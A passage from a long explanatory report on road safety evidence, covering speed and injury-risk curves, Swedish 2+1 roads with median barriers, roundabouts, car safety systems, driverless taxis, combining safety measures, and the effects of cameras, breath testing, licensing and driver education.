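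The German researchers also had to estimate how many crashes were missing from their data, because investigators there attend only when someone may be hurt. Leaving out crashes without injuries makes slow crashes look more dangerous than they are and makes the curve too flat. In the raw data, the 10% point for a car hit on the occupant's own side was 140 km/h. It fell to 70 km/h once the team added the missing crashes, and such a large correction makes the estimate quite uncertain.

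The figure of 75 may also be too high because the German speeds were reconstructed from evidence such as the damage to the cars. Rizzi and Strandroth explain in *Road Safety Analysis*, a chapter of *The Vision Zero Handbook*, that reconstructed speeds can be wrong by around 20%, and that such errors also flatten the curve. Some crashes recorded as fast were slower and easier to survive, so high speeds look safer than they are. With errors of 25%, an authority that used the curve to choose a speed with a 10% risk would be accepting a risk of more than 20%. Collecting data on more crashes doesn't help if their speeds are equally uncertain, so Rizzi and Strandroth prefer a small sample with recorders to a large one without.

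Even by the most favourable estimate, the 70 km/h limit is only just within the 10% threshold, and only for belted people in good cars of equal weight. Sweden's 80 km/h figure also depends on the braking system working.

### How much risk to accept, and for whom

The 10% risk applies to each crash, so a thousand crashes at exactly the threshold speed would kill or seriously injure about a hundred people. Researchers use 10% partly because they have too few serious injuries at low speeds to estimate smaller risks reliably. If an authority would tolerate only 1%, the threshold from Doecke and colleagues would drop from 53 km/h to 28 km/h for head-on crashes and from 71 km/h to 51 km/h for side impacts. A companion study, *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Dutschke and colleagues, 2021), used drivers' speeds before they had any chance to brake and put the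 1% threshold for head-on crashes at 17 km/h.

No speed brings the risk of injury to zero, since a pedestrian can break a bone just by falling over. So even an authority that refuses to name an acceptable number of deaths has to choose an acceptable risk per crash before it can set a speed limit. Doecke treats the question of which risk is acceptable as open. Biomechanical data can be used to work out the speed that matches each level of risk, but not to decide which level to accept.

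The standard curves also assume that the colliding cars weigh the same. When they don't, the lighter car's change in speed is typically up to 20% larger than in an equal match, but in the earlier example of a 1.5-tonne car and a 30-tonne lorry, it is about 1.9 times as large. The car's change in speed would stay at or below 53 km/h only if both vehicles travelled at no more than 28 km/h. Using the German estimate of 75 km/h raises that limit only to 39 km/h. The British panel therefore recommends 20 mph wherever cars and lorries share a road without a barrier, and Swedish researchers have proposed 50 km/h instead of 80 km/h on such roads.

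The safe speed also depends on the victim's age. Rizzi and Strandroth cite evidence that pedestrians over 60 hit at 40 km/h are almost twice as likely as pedestrians in general to suffer a serious injury. Among motorcyclists hit by cars in Germany, a 37-year-old faced a 10% risk of serious injury at a closing speed of 48 km/h, and a 65-year-old faced the same risk at about 30 km/h. A limit set for the average victim therefore protects older people less, and the average victim becomes more fragile as populations age. Newer cars partly offset this, mainly for their occupants.

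The foundation found too little evidence to name any safe speed for cars that leave the road, because the outcome depends so much on what the car hits and at what angle. It advises installing roadside protection designed for the speeds people already drive.

### From average speed to deaths

An injury risk curve applies to a single crash. To predict how many deaths a lower speed would prevent across a whole road network, researchers use a different relationship, because slower traffic has fewer crashes as well as milder ones. The best-known version is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from changes in speed limits:

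deaths after / deaths before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)ⁿ.

The exponents in Nilsson's power model were about 2 for injury crashes, 3 for serious ones and 4 for fatal ones. With an exponent of 4, a 5% cut in mean speed reduces deaths by about 19% (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Rune Elvik reanalysed the evidence in 2009 and put the exponent for deaths at about 4.6 on rural roads and 3.0 in towns, though the urban figure was very uncertain. With those exponents, the same 5% cut would prevent about 21% of deaths on rural roads and 14% in towns.

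In the power model, only the ratio of the two speeds matters. Going from 100 km/h to 90 has the same proportional effect as going from 30 to 27. The rival exponential model depends on the difference instead:

deaths after / deaths before = e^(β × (speed after − speed before)).

β is a constant that researchers estimate from the data. If it is 0.05, for example, a cut of 5 km/h prevents 22% of deaths whatever the starting speed. The power model with an exponent of 4 gives a similar 23% for a cut from 80 to 75 km/h, but 34% for a cut from 50 to 45. The choice of model therefore matters little on country roads but a lot in towns. Elvik has since found that the exponential model fits the data at least as well as the power model. It would also explain why the power model fits best with a smaller exponent in towns. With β fixed, a 1% cut in speed prevents a smaller share of deaths on a slow street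 because it is a cut of fewer km/h.

Both models use the speed people actually drive, which usually falls by much less than the limit does.

### What lower limits in towns have achieved

Studies of British towns show that the effect of a lower speed limit depends heavily on whether the street changes along with the sign. London's older 20 mph zones had humps, narrowings and other features that make fast driving uncomfortable. In 2009, Grundy and colleagues used twenty years of London casualty data to compare streets before and after they became zones, allowing for the general decline in injuries. Casualties fell by about 42% (95% interval 36 to 48%), and injuries did not move to neighbouring streets.

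In 2016, Belfast lowered the limit to 20 mph on 76 city-centre streets using only signs and road markings. Hunter and colleagues compared those streets with others over three years and found that average speed had dropped by less than 1 mph. Casualties fell somewhat, but by no more than chance could explain. The result shows that a new sign on an unchanged street may hardly affect how people drive, but not that signs are useless. A city centre has too few casualties to reveal a modest effect, and its traffic was already slow.

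Wales tried signs on a national scale on 17 September 2023, when it lowered the default limit on roads with street lights from 30 to 20 mph, with few changes to the streets themselves. On the main roads where officials measured traffic, average speed fell by around 4 mph, from about 29 to 25. That is far more than in Belfast, perhaps because drivers met the new limit everywhere and the roads had been faster. In the first year, casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads were about a quarter lower than in the year before. Nilsson's exponent of 2 for injury crashes predicts a 26% fall from that change in speed, so a drop of this size is plausible. However, this comparison covers only two years, and some of the fall may come from chance or from trends already under way.

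Estimates for whole cities elsewhere in Europe are larger. A 2024 review by Yannis and Michelaraki of 40 European cities with 30 km/h limits reported average reductions of 23% in crashes, 37% in deaths and 38% in injuries. The effect of the limit alone is probably smaller. Many of the figures are before-and-after counts from the cities themselves, often without a comparison group, and cities that lower their limits tend to rebuild streets and discourage driving at the same time. A city that only changes its signs, without enforcement such as speed cameras, should expect results closer to those in Wales or Belfast.

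### Why no country applies the limits in full

No country has fully adopted the original Vision Zero limits, according to Nævestad and colleagues. In Norway, they would lower the general limit in towns from 50 km/h to 30, and the limit on most rural roads from 80 to 70. Following the British panel would be more drastic, with traffic at 30 mph on ordinary rural roads that now have a 60 mph limit, and at 20 mph where those roads carry lorries.

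One obstacle to lower speed limits is that they make trips longer. A commuter who drives 30 kilometres each way at 70 km/h instead of 80 loses a little over three minutes per trip, or around 24 hours over a working year. The lower limit only slightly reduces that driver's risk of dying, which is already low, since about one Swede in 50,000 dies on the roads each year. The limit may still be well worth it for the country as a whole, but each driver notices the delay and will almost certainly never know if the limit saved them.

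Many drivers also judge a safe speed by how the road looks. On a wide, straight street a 30 km/h limit seems arbitrary, so they are more likely to ignore it or resent the government that set it. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition against the Welsh limit, in a country of about three million, and in 2024 the government invited councils to put some roads back to 30 mph. New Zealand's government has also reversed many of its lower limits. *The man behind Vision Zero* (Kremer, 2024), a BBC profile of Tingvall, concluded that politicians had yet to accept his idea fully.

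Some of this resistance is reasonable. The strictest limits would make long rural journeys much slower, and people in remote places have few other ways to travel. A road authority can separate the traffic instead of imposing those limits, but that costs far more than speed limit signs, and the authority may never fund it on a road with little traffic.

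## Rebuilding roads and cars so that mistakes do not kill

Where drivers won't accept a speed limit low enough to make head-on crashes survivable, a road authority can physically separate the two directions of traffic. Sweden does this mostly with 2+1 roads, which have three lanes and usually a cable barrier between the two directions. The middle lane changes direction every one to two and a half kilometres so that drivers on each side get a turn to overtake.

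### Sweden's 2+1 roads

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,600 km of two-lane main roads that were 13 metres wide, with very broad shoulders. Almost 100 people died on them every year, a quarter of all deaths on national roads. *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers* (Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson) describes how engineers fitted the new layout onto the existing tarmac. They allowed 3.25 metres for each lane on the two-lane side, 3.5 metres for the single lane, 1.5 metres for the median and 0.75 metres for each shoulder. These widths add up to 13 metres, so the authority rarely had to widen the road.

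Researchers had proposed the idea by 1973, but engineers worried that a broken-down car would block the single lane and that crews would constantly have to repair the cable. Trafikverket's *Median Barriers* reports that there was still considerable scepticism when the first stretch opened north of Gävle in June 1998. A feasibility study had predicted 20 to 30% fewer deaths and severe injuries, or perhaps 50%.

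By July 2003 Sweden had 380 km of these roads on routes closed to slow traffic and cyclists. The road administration's model predicted 28.3 deaths for ordinary roads of this type carrying the same traffic, but 2 people died. Neither was in a car, and one was a cyclist riding against the traffic in the dark. There were 54 deaths and severe injuries in total, compared with a predicted 110.6.

Crashes of all kinds were about 45% more frequent than on comparable roads, mostly because cars hit the cable. This happened 300 times in five years on the Gävle road. Police reports cover about a third of these strikes, and in most of the reported cases the driver had already lost control, for example by skidding or because of a flat tyre.

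The barrier doesn't account for the whole reduction, because crews also cleared trees and rocks from the roadside and laid new surfaces. When Berdica and colleagues compared the roads with others that had cleared roadsides, the reduction in deaths and severe injuries was 46% instead of 51%. The count of two deaths was also lucky, and they expected deaths to fall by 65 to 75% in the long term. Löfqvist (2019), in *Road safety measures on Swedish roads*, a presentation for Trafikverket, put the reduction in deaths at 80% for the years to 2016.

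Sweden later fitted the layout onto roads only 9 metres wide, with fewer places to overtake. Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, compared these roads before and after rebuilding, using other rural state roads to adjust for changes in traffic and the general decline in injuries. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 62%, or by 71% excluding junctions. They also checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of a road with an unusually bad record to improve even if nothing is done to it, and found that it made little difference.

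The data were limited, however. Vadeby reported an overall fall of 50% in a conference paper the same year. Both figures are impressive because the speed limit on almost all the roads was raised from 90 to 100 km/h at the same time.

*The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, from the road-rating charity iRAP, reproduces earlier results from the Swedish researcher Arne Carlsson that help separate the effects of the barrier, the lanes and the speed limit.

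| Type of 2+1 road | Speed limit | Fall in deaths and serious injuries for the same traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road, barrier | 90 km/h | 63% |
| Ordinary road, barrier | 110 km/h | 39% |
| Road closed to slow traffic, barrier | 90 km/h | 62% |
| Road closed to slow traffic, barrier | 110 km/h | 57% |
| Painted lines only | 90 km/h | 31% |

Roads with a barrier between the lanes did about twice as well as roads with the same lanes separated only by paint. Wherever the authorities allowed 110 km/h, they gave up part of the safety gain. That may be a reasonable trade, since people get home sooner and the road is still safer than it was. But a government that raises limits on its rebuilt roads shouldn't expect the full gain.

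Norwegian researchers reached a similar figure by modelling injuries across the national and county road network instead of following roads over time. Nævestad and colleagues report that roads with a median barrier have a 66% lower risk of death or serious injury than otherwise similar roads without one. This kind of comparison can mislead if roads with barriers are better in ways the model doesn't include, and a before-and-after study can mislead if something else changed at the same time. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that they roughly agree.

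The next step up is a full motorway, with two lanes each way and no crossing traffic. Elvik, Ulstein and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation*, studied the E6 through Østfold, which was rebuilt as a motorway from an undivided two-lane road. The number of people killed or seriously injured on it fell by 85%, from 71 in the seven years from 1996 to 11 in the seven years from 2009, after the rebuilding. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because of improvements in cars and regression to the mean. After allowing for this, Elvik and colleagues estimated that the motorway reduced deaths and serious injuries by 75%.

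The number of crashes with any injury on the E6 fell much less, from 185 to 123, but these crashes became much less severe. There were 38 deaths or serious injuries for every 100 injury crashes before the rebuilding, and 9 afterwards.

### Where barriers fail

A median barrier does not protect a driver who runs off the outer edge of the road. Of the 54 deaths and severe injuries on the early Swedish roads, 34 happened in single-vehicle crashes, typically when the vehicle ran off to the right, sometimes after bouncing off the cable. Roads with a 90 km/h limit had 30% fewer severe crashes of this kind than expected, but roads with a 110 km/h limit had no fewer.

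Motorcyclists have objected to barriers most strongly, because a sliding rider can hit an exposed post. TRL's *Motorcyclists and Barriers on the SRN*, a British research report, confirms that most barriers were not designed with riders in mind and that the posts' sharp edges can cause severe injuries. According to IAM RoadSmart's *Crash barriers* (2016), riders who hit a barrier are 15 times more likely to die than car occupants who do.

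That ratio is alarming, but riders are far more exposed than car occupants in almost any crash. In Sweden, riders seem to be safer on roads with barriers than on roads without, which is the comparison that matters for the policy. Löfqvist reports that their risk of death or serious injury is 40 to 50% lower on 2+1 roads with a cable barrier, presumably because an oncoming car is even more dangerous to them than a post. They still benefit less than people in cars, and since 2015 Swedish guidelines have required softer barriers without sharp edges or protruding posts.

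Three-lane roads can also be worse for pedestrians and cyclists. They have less shoulder to walk or ride on, and the barrier makes them harder to cross. Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in an overview of Swedish practice, concede that planners sometimes neglect to build the separate paths these groups then need. Vadeby and Björketun excluded crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, so we can't tell from their 62% figure whether these problems have led to deaths.

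The largest limitation is that most roads have no barrier. At the end of 2022, Sweden had 5,620 km of road with barriers, which according to Hurtig and colleagues made up only 6% of the national network but carried more than half of its traffic. Another 8,870 km had no barrier and still had limits of 90 or 100 km/h. Lowering the limit to 80 km/h leaves much of the danger, because about two-thirds of that year's fatal head-on collisions happened on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h.

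A cheaper option is to mill grooves into the centre line, so that the tyres rumble when a car drifts. Vadeby and Björketun found that this reduced deaths and serious injuries by about 15% on ordinary two-lane roads. The grooves can wake a dozing driver but can't stop the car, which is probably why they are so much less effective than a barrier.

### Roundabouts

Junctions need a different solution, because the traffic has to cross. A driver who misses a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed, whereas cars that collide on a roundabout do so at lower speeds and shallower angles.

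Suppose two cars of equal mass travel at speeds v₁ and v₂, and their directions differ by an angle θ. The speed of one relative to the other is

v = √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ).

If both cars are travelling at 70 km/h and meet at right angles, their relative speed v is 99 km/h, and each car's velocity changes by about half of that. If both are travelling at 30 km/h on a roundabout and meet at an angle of 30 degrees, v is about 16 km/h. The first collision has roughly 40 times as much energy to crush metal and injure people. A junction can therefore have more collisions but fewer deaths. Trafikverket's *Roundabouts* recommends traffic lights for an authority that wants as few crashes as possible, and a roundabout for one that wants to prevent serious injuries.

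The best summary of the evidence is Elvik's *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), a meta-analysis of 44 studies. It estimates that roundabouts reduce fatal crashes by about 65% and injury crashes by about 40%, with no clear effect on crashes that damage only property. Nævestad and colleagues cite the same work for a fall in deaths of just over 70%, and CMF Clearinghouse's *Convert intersection to roundabout* (2018), an entry in an American federal database, lists 72%. The 72% estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so it is compatible with 65%.

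Some places have done better than the average. After Minnesota built 144 roundabouts, the rate of fatal crashes at those junctions fell by 86%, though minor collisions became more common, according to Daily Reporter's *MnDOT study* (2017). But engineers tend to build roundabouts where people have recently been killed, so some of that fall may be regression to the mean.

Cyclists benefit less from roundabouts than drivers do, and some researchers have found that cyclists' injuries increase after a conversion. A driver leaving the roundabout can easily cut across a cyclist riding around its outer edge. *Safe roundabouts for cyclists* (Jensen, 2017), a study of 255 Danish conversions, found that the effect on cyclists, as on everyone else, depended heavily on the speed limits of the roads leading in. Eveby and Håkansson note that roundabouts built for safety are often smaller and tighter than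 those built to keep cars moving, and a wide one that lets drivers go through quickly loses much of the benefit.

### Cars that protect people and cars that intervene

Carmakers first made crashes more survivable, with stronger cabins, airbags and crumple zones. Since 1997, Euro NCAP has crash-tested new models in a laboratory and rated them with stars. In 2010, the Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall used data from two-car collisions to test whether cars with more stars protected people better on real roads. People in five-star cars had a 68% lower risk of death (plus or minus 32 percentage points) and a 23% lower risk of death or serious injury than people in two-star cars.

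Star ratings from different years aren't comparable, because Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder. A new five-star car in 2030 should be considerably safer than one from 2020. A small five-star car can still fare badly in a crash with a large one, because a high rating doesn't make up for the difference in weight.

Seat belt reminders are a much simpler device. In the mid-1990s, only about 40% of the car occupants killed in Sweden were wearing a belt, although most Swedes wore one. Eveby and Håkansson recount that a group of researchers, officials and manufacturers looked into why. Most people who didn't buckle up already approved of seat belts, so a campaign to persuade them would have achieved little. The group wrote a specification for a reminder, and Euro NCAP began rewarding cars that had one. A 2008 study found that 97.5% of drivers wore belts in cars with a reminder, compared with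 85.8% in cars without. People who choose newer cars may be more careful anyway, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Other systems are meant to prevent the crash. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. It can't help a driver who enters a bend faster than the tyres can grip. Lie, Tingvall and colleagues measured its effect in 2006 by comparing crashes it could influence with rear-end crashes on dry roads, which it shouldn't affect. They estimated it prevented about 22% of serious and fatal crashes, and around half of those in which a driver lost control on a wet or icy road. The EU has required it in all new cars since 2014.

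Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't. Jessica Cicchino, of America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found in 2017 that cars with the system ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without it. These crashes rarely kill anyone, so the system reduces deaths by much less than half. In a later study, she found that versions able to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27%. She found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning, and many pedestrians die in those conditions.

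The EU now requires most of this equipment. Since July 2024 every new car must have emergency braking that responds to other vehicles, lane-keeping that steers a drifting car back, a drowsiness warning and speed assistance. Since July 2026 the braking must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists.

Speed assistance is the weakest of these requirements. Eveby and Håkansson distinguish three kinds. An open system warns drivers who exceed the limit, a half-open one makes the accelerator harder to press, and a closed one prevents the car from exceeding the limit. EU law accepts a warning, which drivers can switch off. Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that compulsory closed systems would prevent 37% of fatal crashes in Britain, more than almost any other single change to cars could achieve. The systems sometimes misread a sign or rely on an outdated map, which is a good reason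 to let drivers override them briefly but a weaker reason to let drivers switch them off entirely, especially in a country like Sweden, where almost half of the traffic on state roads is speeding.

### What the rules for cars leave out

Nævestad and colleagues conclude that the most important risk factors in cars are still unregulated. The first of the three they name is top speed. Manufacturers can legally sell cars capable of well over 200 km/h, although the only public roads where anyone may drive that fast are the unrestricted sections of German motorways, where the government recommends no more than 130 km/h. Technology that holds a car to the speed limit has existed for more than 30 years.

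Their second concern is mass. A heavier car protects its own occupants by passing more of the impact on to the other car. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the lighter car changes speed by 71 km/h and the heavier one by 29, whereas two cars of equal mass would each change by 50. Nævestad and colleagues call this a zero-sum game. It is probably worse than zero-sum, because the risk of serious injury rises so steeply with the change in speed that people in the lighter car lose more than people in the heavier one gain.

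One proposal is for every passenger car to weigh between 800 and 1,000 kg. This would rule out almost all electric cars now on sale, so no government is likely to adopt it soon. A tax on weight would be easier to introduce and would also encourage lighter cars.

The third is the danger that a car poses to people outside it. Many large SUVs have a tall, vertical front and hard engine parts just under the bonnet. Since 2005 the EU has required new models to pass tests in which engineers fire dummy heads and legs at the front of the car, but no rule limits how tall or blunt that front may be. Nævestad and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that no rules cover this danger.

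Tram designers have done more to protect pedestrians. Oslo's newer trams have a rounded front that slopes backwards to push pedestrians aside and sits low to keep them from going underneath. But if someone does end up under a tram with so little clearance, the tram can crush them, as happened in three accidents on the Bergen light railway.

Norway can do little about this alone, because the rules for cars are international. Its road authority is responsible for protecting people from cars that can reach 200 km/h and SUVs with blunt fronts, but has no power to keep them off the market.

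### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars eliminate human drivers' mistakes but make some of their own. By 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, was claiming to be 8 to 12 times safer than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. That would mean 88 to 92% fewer crashes of the kind Waymo counts.

In the most detailed published comparison, the Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. Their 2025 study compared Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that federal regulators require, with human drivers' crash records from the same cities, matched by type of vehicle and road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was at junctions, where crashes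 between vehicles that injured someone were 96% rarer (95% interval 87 to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash studied.

These are strong results, though the company's own staff produced them. People don't report every minor collision to the police, so the benchmark for injuries includes an estimate of the unreported ones. This matters less for serious crashes, which are more likely to be reported. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That makes it the right average for predicting what happens if driverless taxis replace typical traffic, but a sober person in a new car would do better than the benchmark. Waymo also chose where to operate, starting in cities with little snow.

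Deaths are still too rare to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads per 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving fleet drives N miles without a death, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its death rate is about 3/N per mile. The fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that it is no worse than human drivers, and 2.5 billion to show that it is ten times safer.

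Driverless cars can also fail in ways that people wouldn't. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, then pulled over as its software required, dragging her about six metres. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a mistake like this can recur anywhere until the company fixes the software.

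People disagree about how safe these cars should have to be. The Streetsblog USA article is by Marco Conner, a lawyer for Families for Safe Streets, an American group that represents crash victims. The group argues that "safer than a human" is far too low a standard, since human drivers kill about 40,000 Americans a year. It wants regulators to license a driverless system only if the system is at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and at least as safe as they are in every condition it is approved for, such as night or motorway driving.

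A fleet can meet the first requirement and still fail the second. Suppose its crash rate is a twentieth of the human rate on 95% of its miles and 1.05 times the human rate on the other 5%, which it drives in heavy rain. If people crash equally often in both conditions, the fleet's average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.1 of the human rate, which makes it ten times safer overall. Under the group's rule, the company would still have to keep its cars off the road in heavy rain until they improved, because they crash more often than people do in those conditions.

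The main argument against such a high standard is that people die while companies work towards it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this in 2017 and found that allowing driverless cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than people would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were 75 or 90% safer. This was partly because the cars would improve faster with experience. Their argument is weaker if the leading system is already close to ten times safer, because the wait would then be short, but it still applies to companies further behind. It also depends on the public tolerating crashes by cars only slightly better than human drivers, and Cruise lost its California permit within weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

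Conner's group also wants regulators to certify these cars in stages, as they do aircraft, starting with simulations and limited trials. It takes so many miles of driving to measure the death rate that regulators would have to judge the cars by injuries and near misses for years in any case.

### Why the savings don't add up

Each percentage so far describes one measure used on its own. Planners usually combine several, and they can easily count the same saved life twice. In an invented example, a set of two-lane roads has 100 deaths, of which 50 are in head-on crashes, 30 happen when a car leaves the road and 20 have other causes. A median barrier prevents 90% of the head-on deaths. Lane-keeping in every car prevents 40% of the deaths from drifting, whether the car drifts into oncoming traffic or off the road.

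| Deaths | Neither measure | Barrier only | Lane-keeping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 50 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Other | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 68 | 41 |

The barrier alone saves 45% and lane-keeping alone saves 32%. Adding the two gives 77%, which is plainly wrong, because with a few more measures the total would pass 100%. The usual method is to multiply the remaining risks:

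1 − (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 63%.

But the true saving in the example is 59%. Multiplying assumes that lane-keeping prevents the same share of the deaths that remain after the barrier as of the original 100. In fact, the barrier has already prevented most of the head-on deaths that lane-keeping would have helped with, so a larger share of the remaining deaths have causes that lane-keeping can't influence. Lane-keeping saves 32 lives on its own but only 14 on roads that already have a barrier.

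The two measures together save even fewer lives if they fail in the same crashes. If the five head-on deaths that the barrier fails to prevent all involve drivers going too fast for lane-keeping to help, 43 people die instead of 41.

Some measures strengthen each other instead. Emergency braking that cuts impact speed by 20 km/h can make a crash one that the crumple zone and seat belt can handle. Elvik lists these interactions among the problems of choosing the best mix of measures. They are hard to measure because each combination needs enough crashes of its own to study. Even a single road feature can have different effects in different surroundings. A review by Norway's transport research institute, TØI (2023), found that roads with wider lanes have fewer crashes on average, but that the relationship varies by road type.

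## Using enforcement and education, and what they achieve

Barriers take years to build and safer cars take decades to replace older ones, but a government can change a law or send out more police within months. Enforcement deters people from breaking a rule when they expect to get caught and the penalty is quick and severe enough to matter. Education is meant to change people's knowledge, skills and values, but it has a much weaker record than enforcement.

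### Speed cameras

A fixed camera makes a fine for speeding very likely at one point on the road, and local drivers soon learn where it is. Many brake just before it and speed up afterwards. Average-speed cameras remove the advantage of doing this. They photograph number plates at two points, and a computer calculates each car's average speed from the time between them. If the cameras are 3 km apart on a road with an 80 km/h limit, a legal trip takes at least 135 seconds. A driver who covers the distance in 120 seconds has averaged 90 km/h, even if he slowed down at both cameras.

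The meta-analysis *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* estimates that fixed cameras reduce crashes by about 20%, with a smaller effect farther from the camera. It estimates that average-speed cameras reduce all crashes by 30% and crashes that kill or seriously injure someone by 56%. Those two figures come from only four studies, but *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) found a similar result at 14 Norwegian sites, where the number of people killed or severely injured fell by 49 to 54% after allowing for traffic and the general trend. Injury crashes fell by only 12 to 22%, so the cameras seem to have made crashes less severe as well as less frequent.

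The meta-analysis also found a 51% fall in fatal crashes at fixed cameras, which is probably too high because of regression to the mean. A College of Policing summary of 51 studies gives a more believable fall of 21% for severe and fatal crashes together.

Results for red-light cameras are less consistent. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes one review that found fewer casualty crashes and another that found right-angle collisions fell by about 10% while rear-end collisions rose by 40%, presumably because drivers braked harder for the lights. The overview graded eleven reviews of enforcement and rated none above moderate quality, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

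### Breath tests, seat belts and helmets

Random breath testing lets police stop and test any driver without suspicion, so drunk drivers can't avoid being tested by driving carefully. New South Wales began it in December 1982, and police carried out close to a million tests in the first year, with heavy publicity. Road deaths in the state fell from 1,253 in 1982 to 966 in 1983, then stayed near 1,000 for several years. Most places have seen smaller reductions. Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa pooled 40 studies of drink-driving checkpoints in 2009 and estimated that the checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by at least 17%.

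Seat belt laws have some of the best results of any traffic law. British governments urged drivers to wear seat belts throughout the 1970s, but by the end of 1982 only about 40% did. A law requiring them took effect on 31 January 1983 and raised this to over 90% almost immediately. Using monthly casualty figures, Harvey and Durbin (1986) estimated that deaths and serious injuries fell by 23% among drivers and 30% among front-seat passengers.

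The effect of a seat belt law also depends on the power police have to enforce it. Some American states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while others let them fine the driver only after stopping the car for another reason. A 2001 review by Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found that the stricter kind of law reduced deaths by about 8% more than the weaker kind. *Identification and Safety Effects of Road User Related Measures*, a European review (Theofilatos, Dragomanovic and colleagues, 2017), found that belt laws and policing work especially well together.

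Motorcycle helmet laws in the US show what can happen when governments remove a safety rule. In 1966 Congress threatened to withhold road funding from states without a helmet law, and nearly all of them passed one. Congress dropped the threat in 1976, and about half the states soon repealed or weakened their laws. Watson, Zador and Wilks estimated in 1980 that these changes increased motorcyclists' deaths by almost 40%.

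Michigan's more recent repeal had a less dramatic result. In 2012 the state let most riders aged 21 or over go without a helmet. Carter and colleagues found that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93% to 71%, and the share of injured riders in trauma centres who had head injuries rose from 43% to 50%. The share of crashes that killed the rider hardly changed, although the study included too few deaths to rule out a moderate increase.

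### Penalty points and graduated licences

A fine means little to a rich driver, who can afford to pay it again. Penalty points add up until the driver loses the licence, so each further offence has more serious consequences. In 2012 Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño pooled studies from around the world and found that points systems initially reduced crashes, deaths and injuries by 15 to 20%, but that the effect wore off within 18 months. One likely reason is that drivers learn the police catch them no more often than before.

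Graduated licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. They first drive with a supervisor, then alone but not late at night or with several young passengers. A 2011 Cochrane review found that 16-year-olds' crash rates fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year of such schemes. Also in 2011, Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states and found that strong schemes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. Across all teenagers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some teenagers may have waited to drive until 18, when many states no longer applied the restrictions, and so started with less practice.

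Restrictions on older drivers have done worse. Theofilatos and colleagues rate routine screening of drivers above a certain age as ineffective or counterproductive. Siren and Meng found that after Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers, their fatal crashes did not fall, and more older people died as pedestrians and cyclists. People who give up driving still have to travel, often with less protection.

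### Driver training, school programmes and campaigns

Researchers have tested driver education in randomised trials, which are unusual in road safety. In the largest, around 1980, they assigned some 16,000 high-school students in DeKalb County, Georgia, to an intensive course, a shorter course or no course. Roberts and Kwan reviewed this trial and two smaller ones for Cochrane and found no evidence that the courses reduced crashes. The courses did lead teenagers to get their licences sooner, so they drove more at the most dangerous age.

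Courses for people who already have a licence do little better. Ker and colleagues pooled 24 trials with more than 300,000 drivers. Drivers offered training had 2% fewer crashes (95% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 1% more). Even a 2% reduction might justify a very cheap course, but the trials were large enough to rule out a big average benefit. Many of the trials tested letters and group sessions for Americans with poor driving records, so a better course could conceivably do more.

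One reason for these results is that most people who speed already know the limit. Training can also increase drivers' confidence more than their skill. After Norway made skid training compulsory for new drivers, young men had more crashes on slippery roads, apparently because they felt able to take more risks (Glad, 1988).

For children, the main problem is a lack of evidence that education prevents injuries. In 2002, Duperrex and colleagues found 15 randomised trials of pedestrian education, nearly all with children. Some programmes improved how children crossed the road, but no trial measured injuries. Theofilatos and colleagues rate such training as probably effective, but they accept changes in behaviour or attitudes as evidence when crash data are missing. That standard is generous, because these changes are only indirect evidence that fewer children get hurt.

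Publicity helps when it accompanies policing. Vaa and colleagues estimated in 2004 that mass-media campaigns alone had no effect on crashes, while campaigns combined with enforcement reduced them by about 13%. The police can stop only a small share of drivers, but advertisements about checkpoints can convince many more that they might be stopped.

### France after 2002

In 2001 France had 13.8 road deaths per 100,000 people, a poor record for a rich country. *Improving the safety effect of speed camera programs through innovations* (Blais and Carnis, 2015) notes that a driver could exceed the limit by 10 km/h for more than 2,000 hours before the police caught him, so someone who sped for an hour a day could expect to go over five years without being caught. On 14 July 2002 President Jacques Chirac made road safety a national priority. That autumn his government announced automatic cameras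 and heavier penalties, and the first permanent cameras began working in November 2003.

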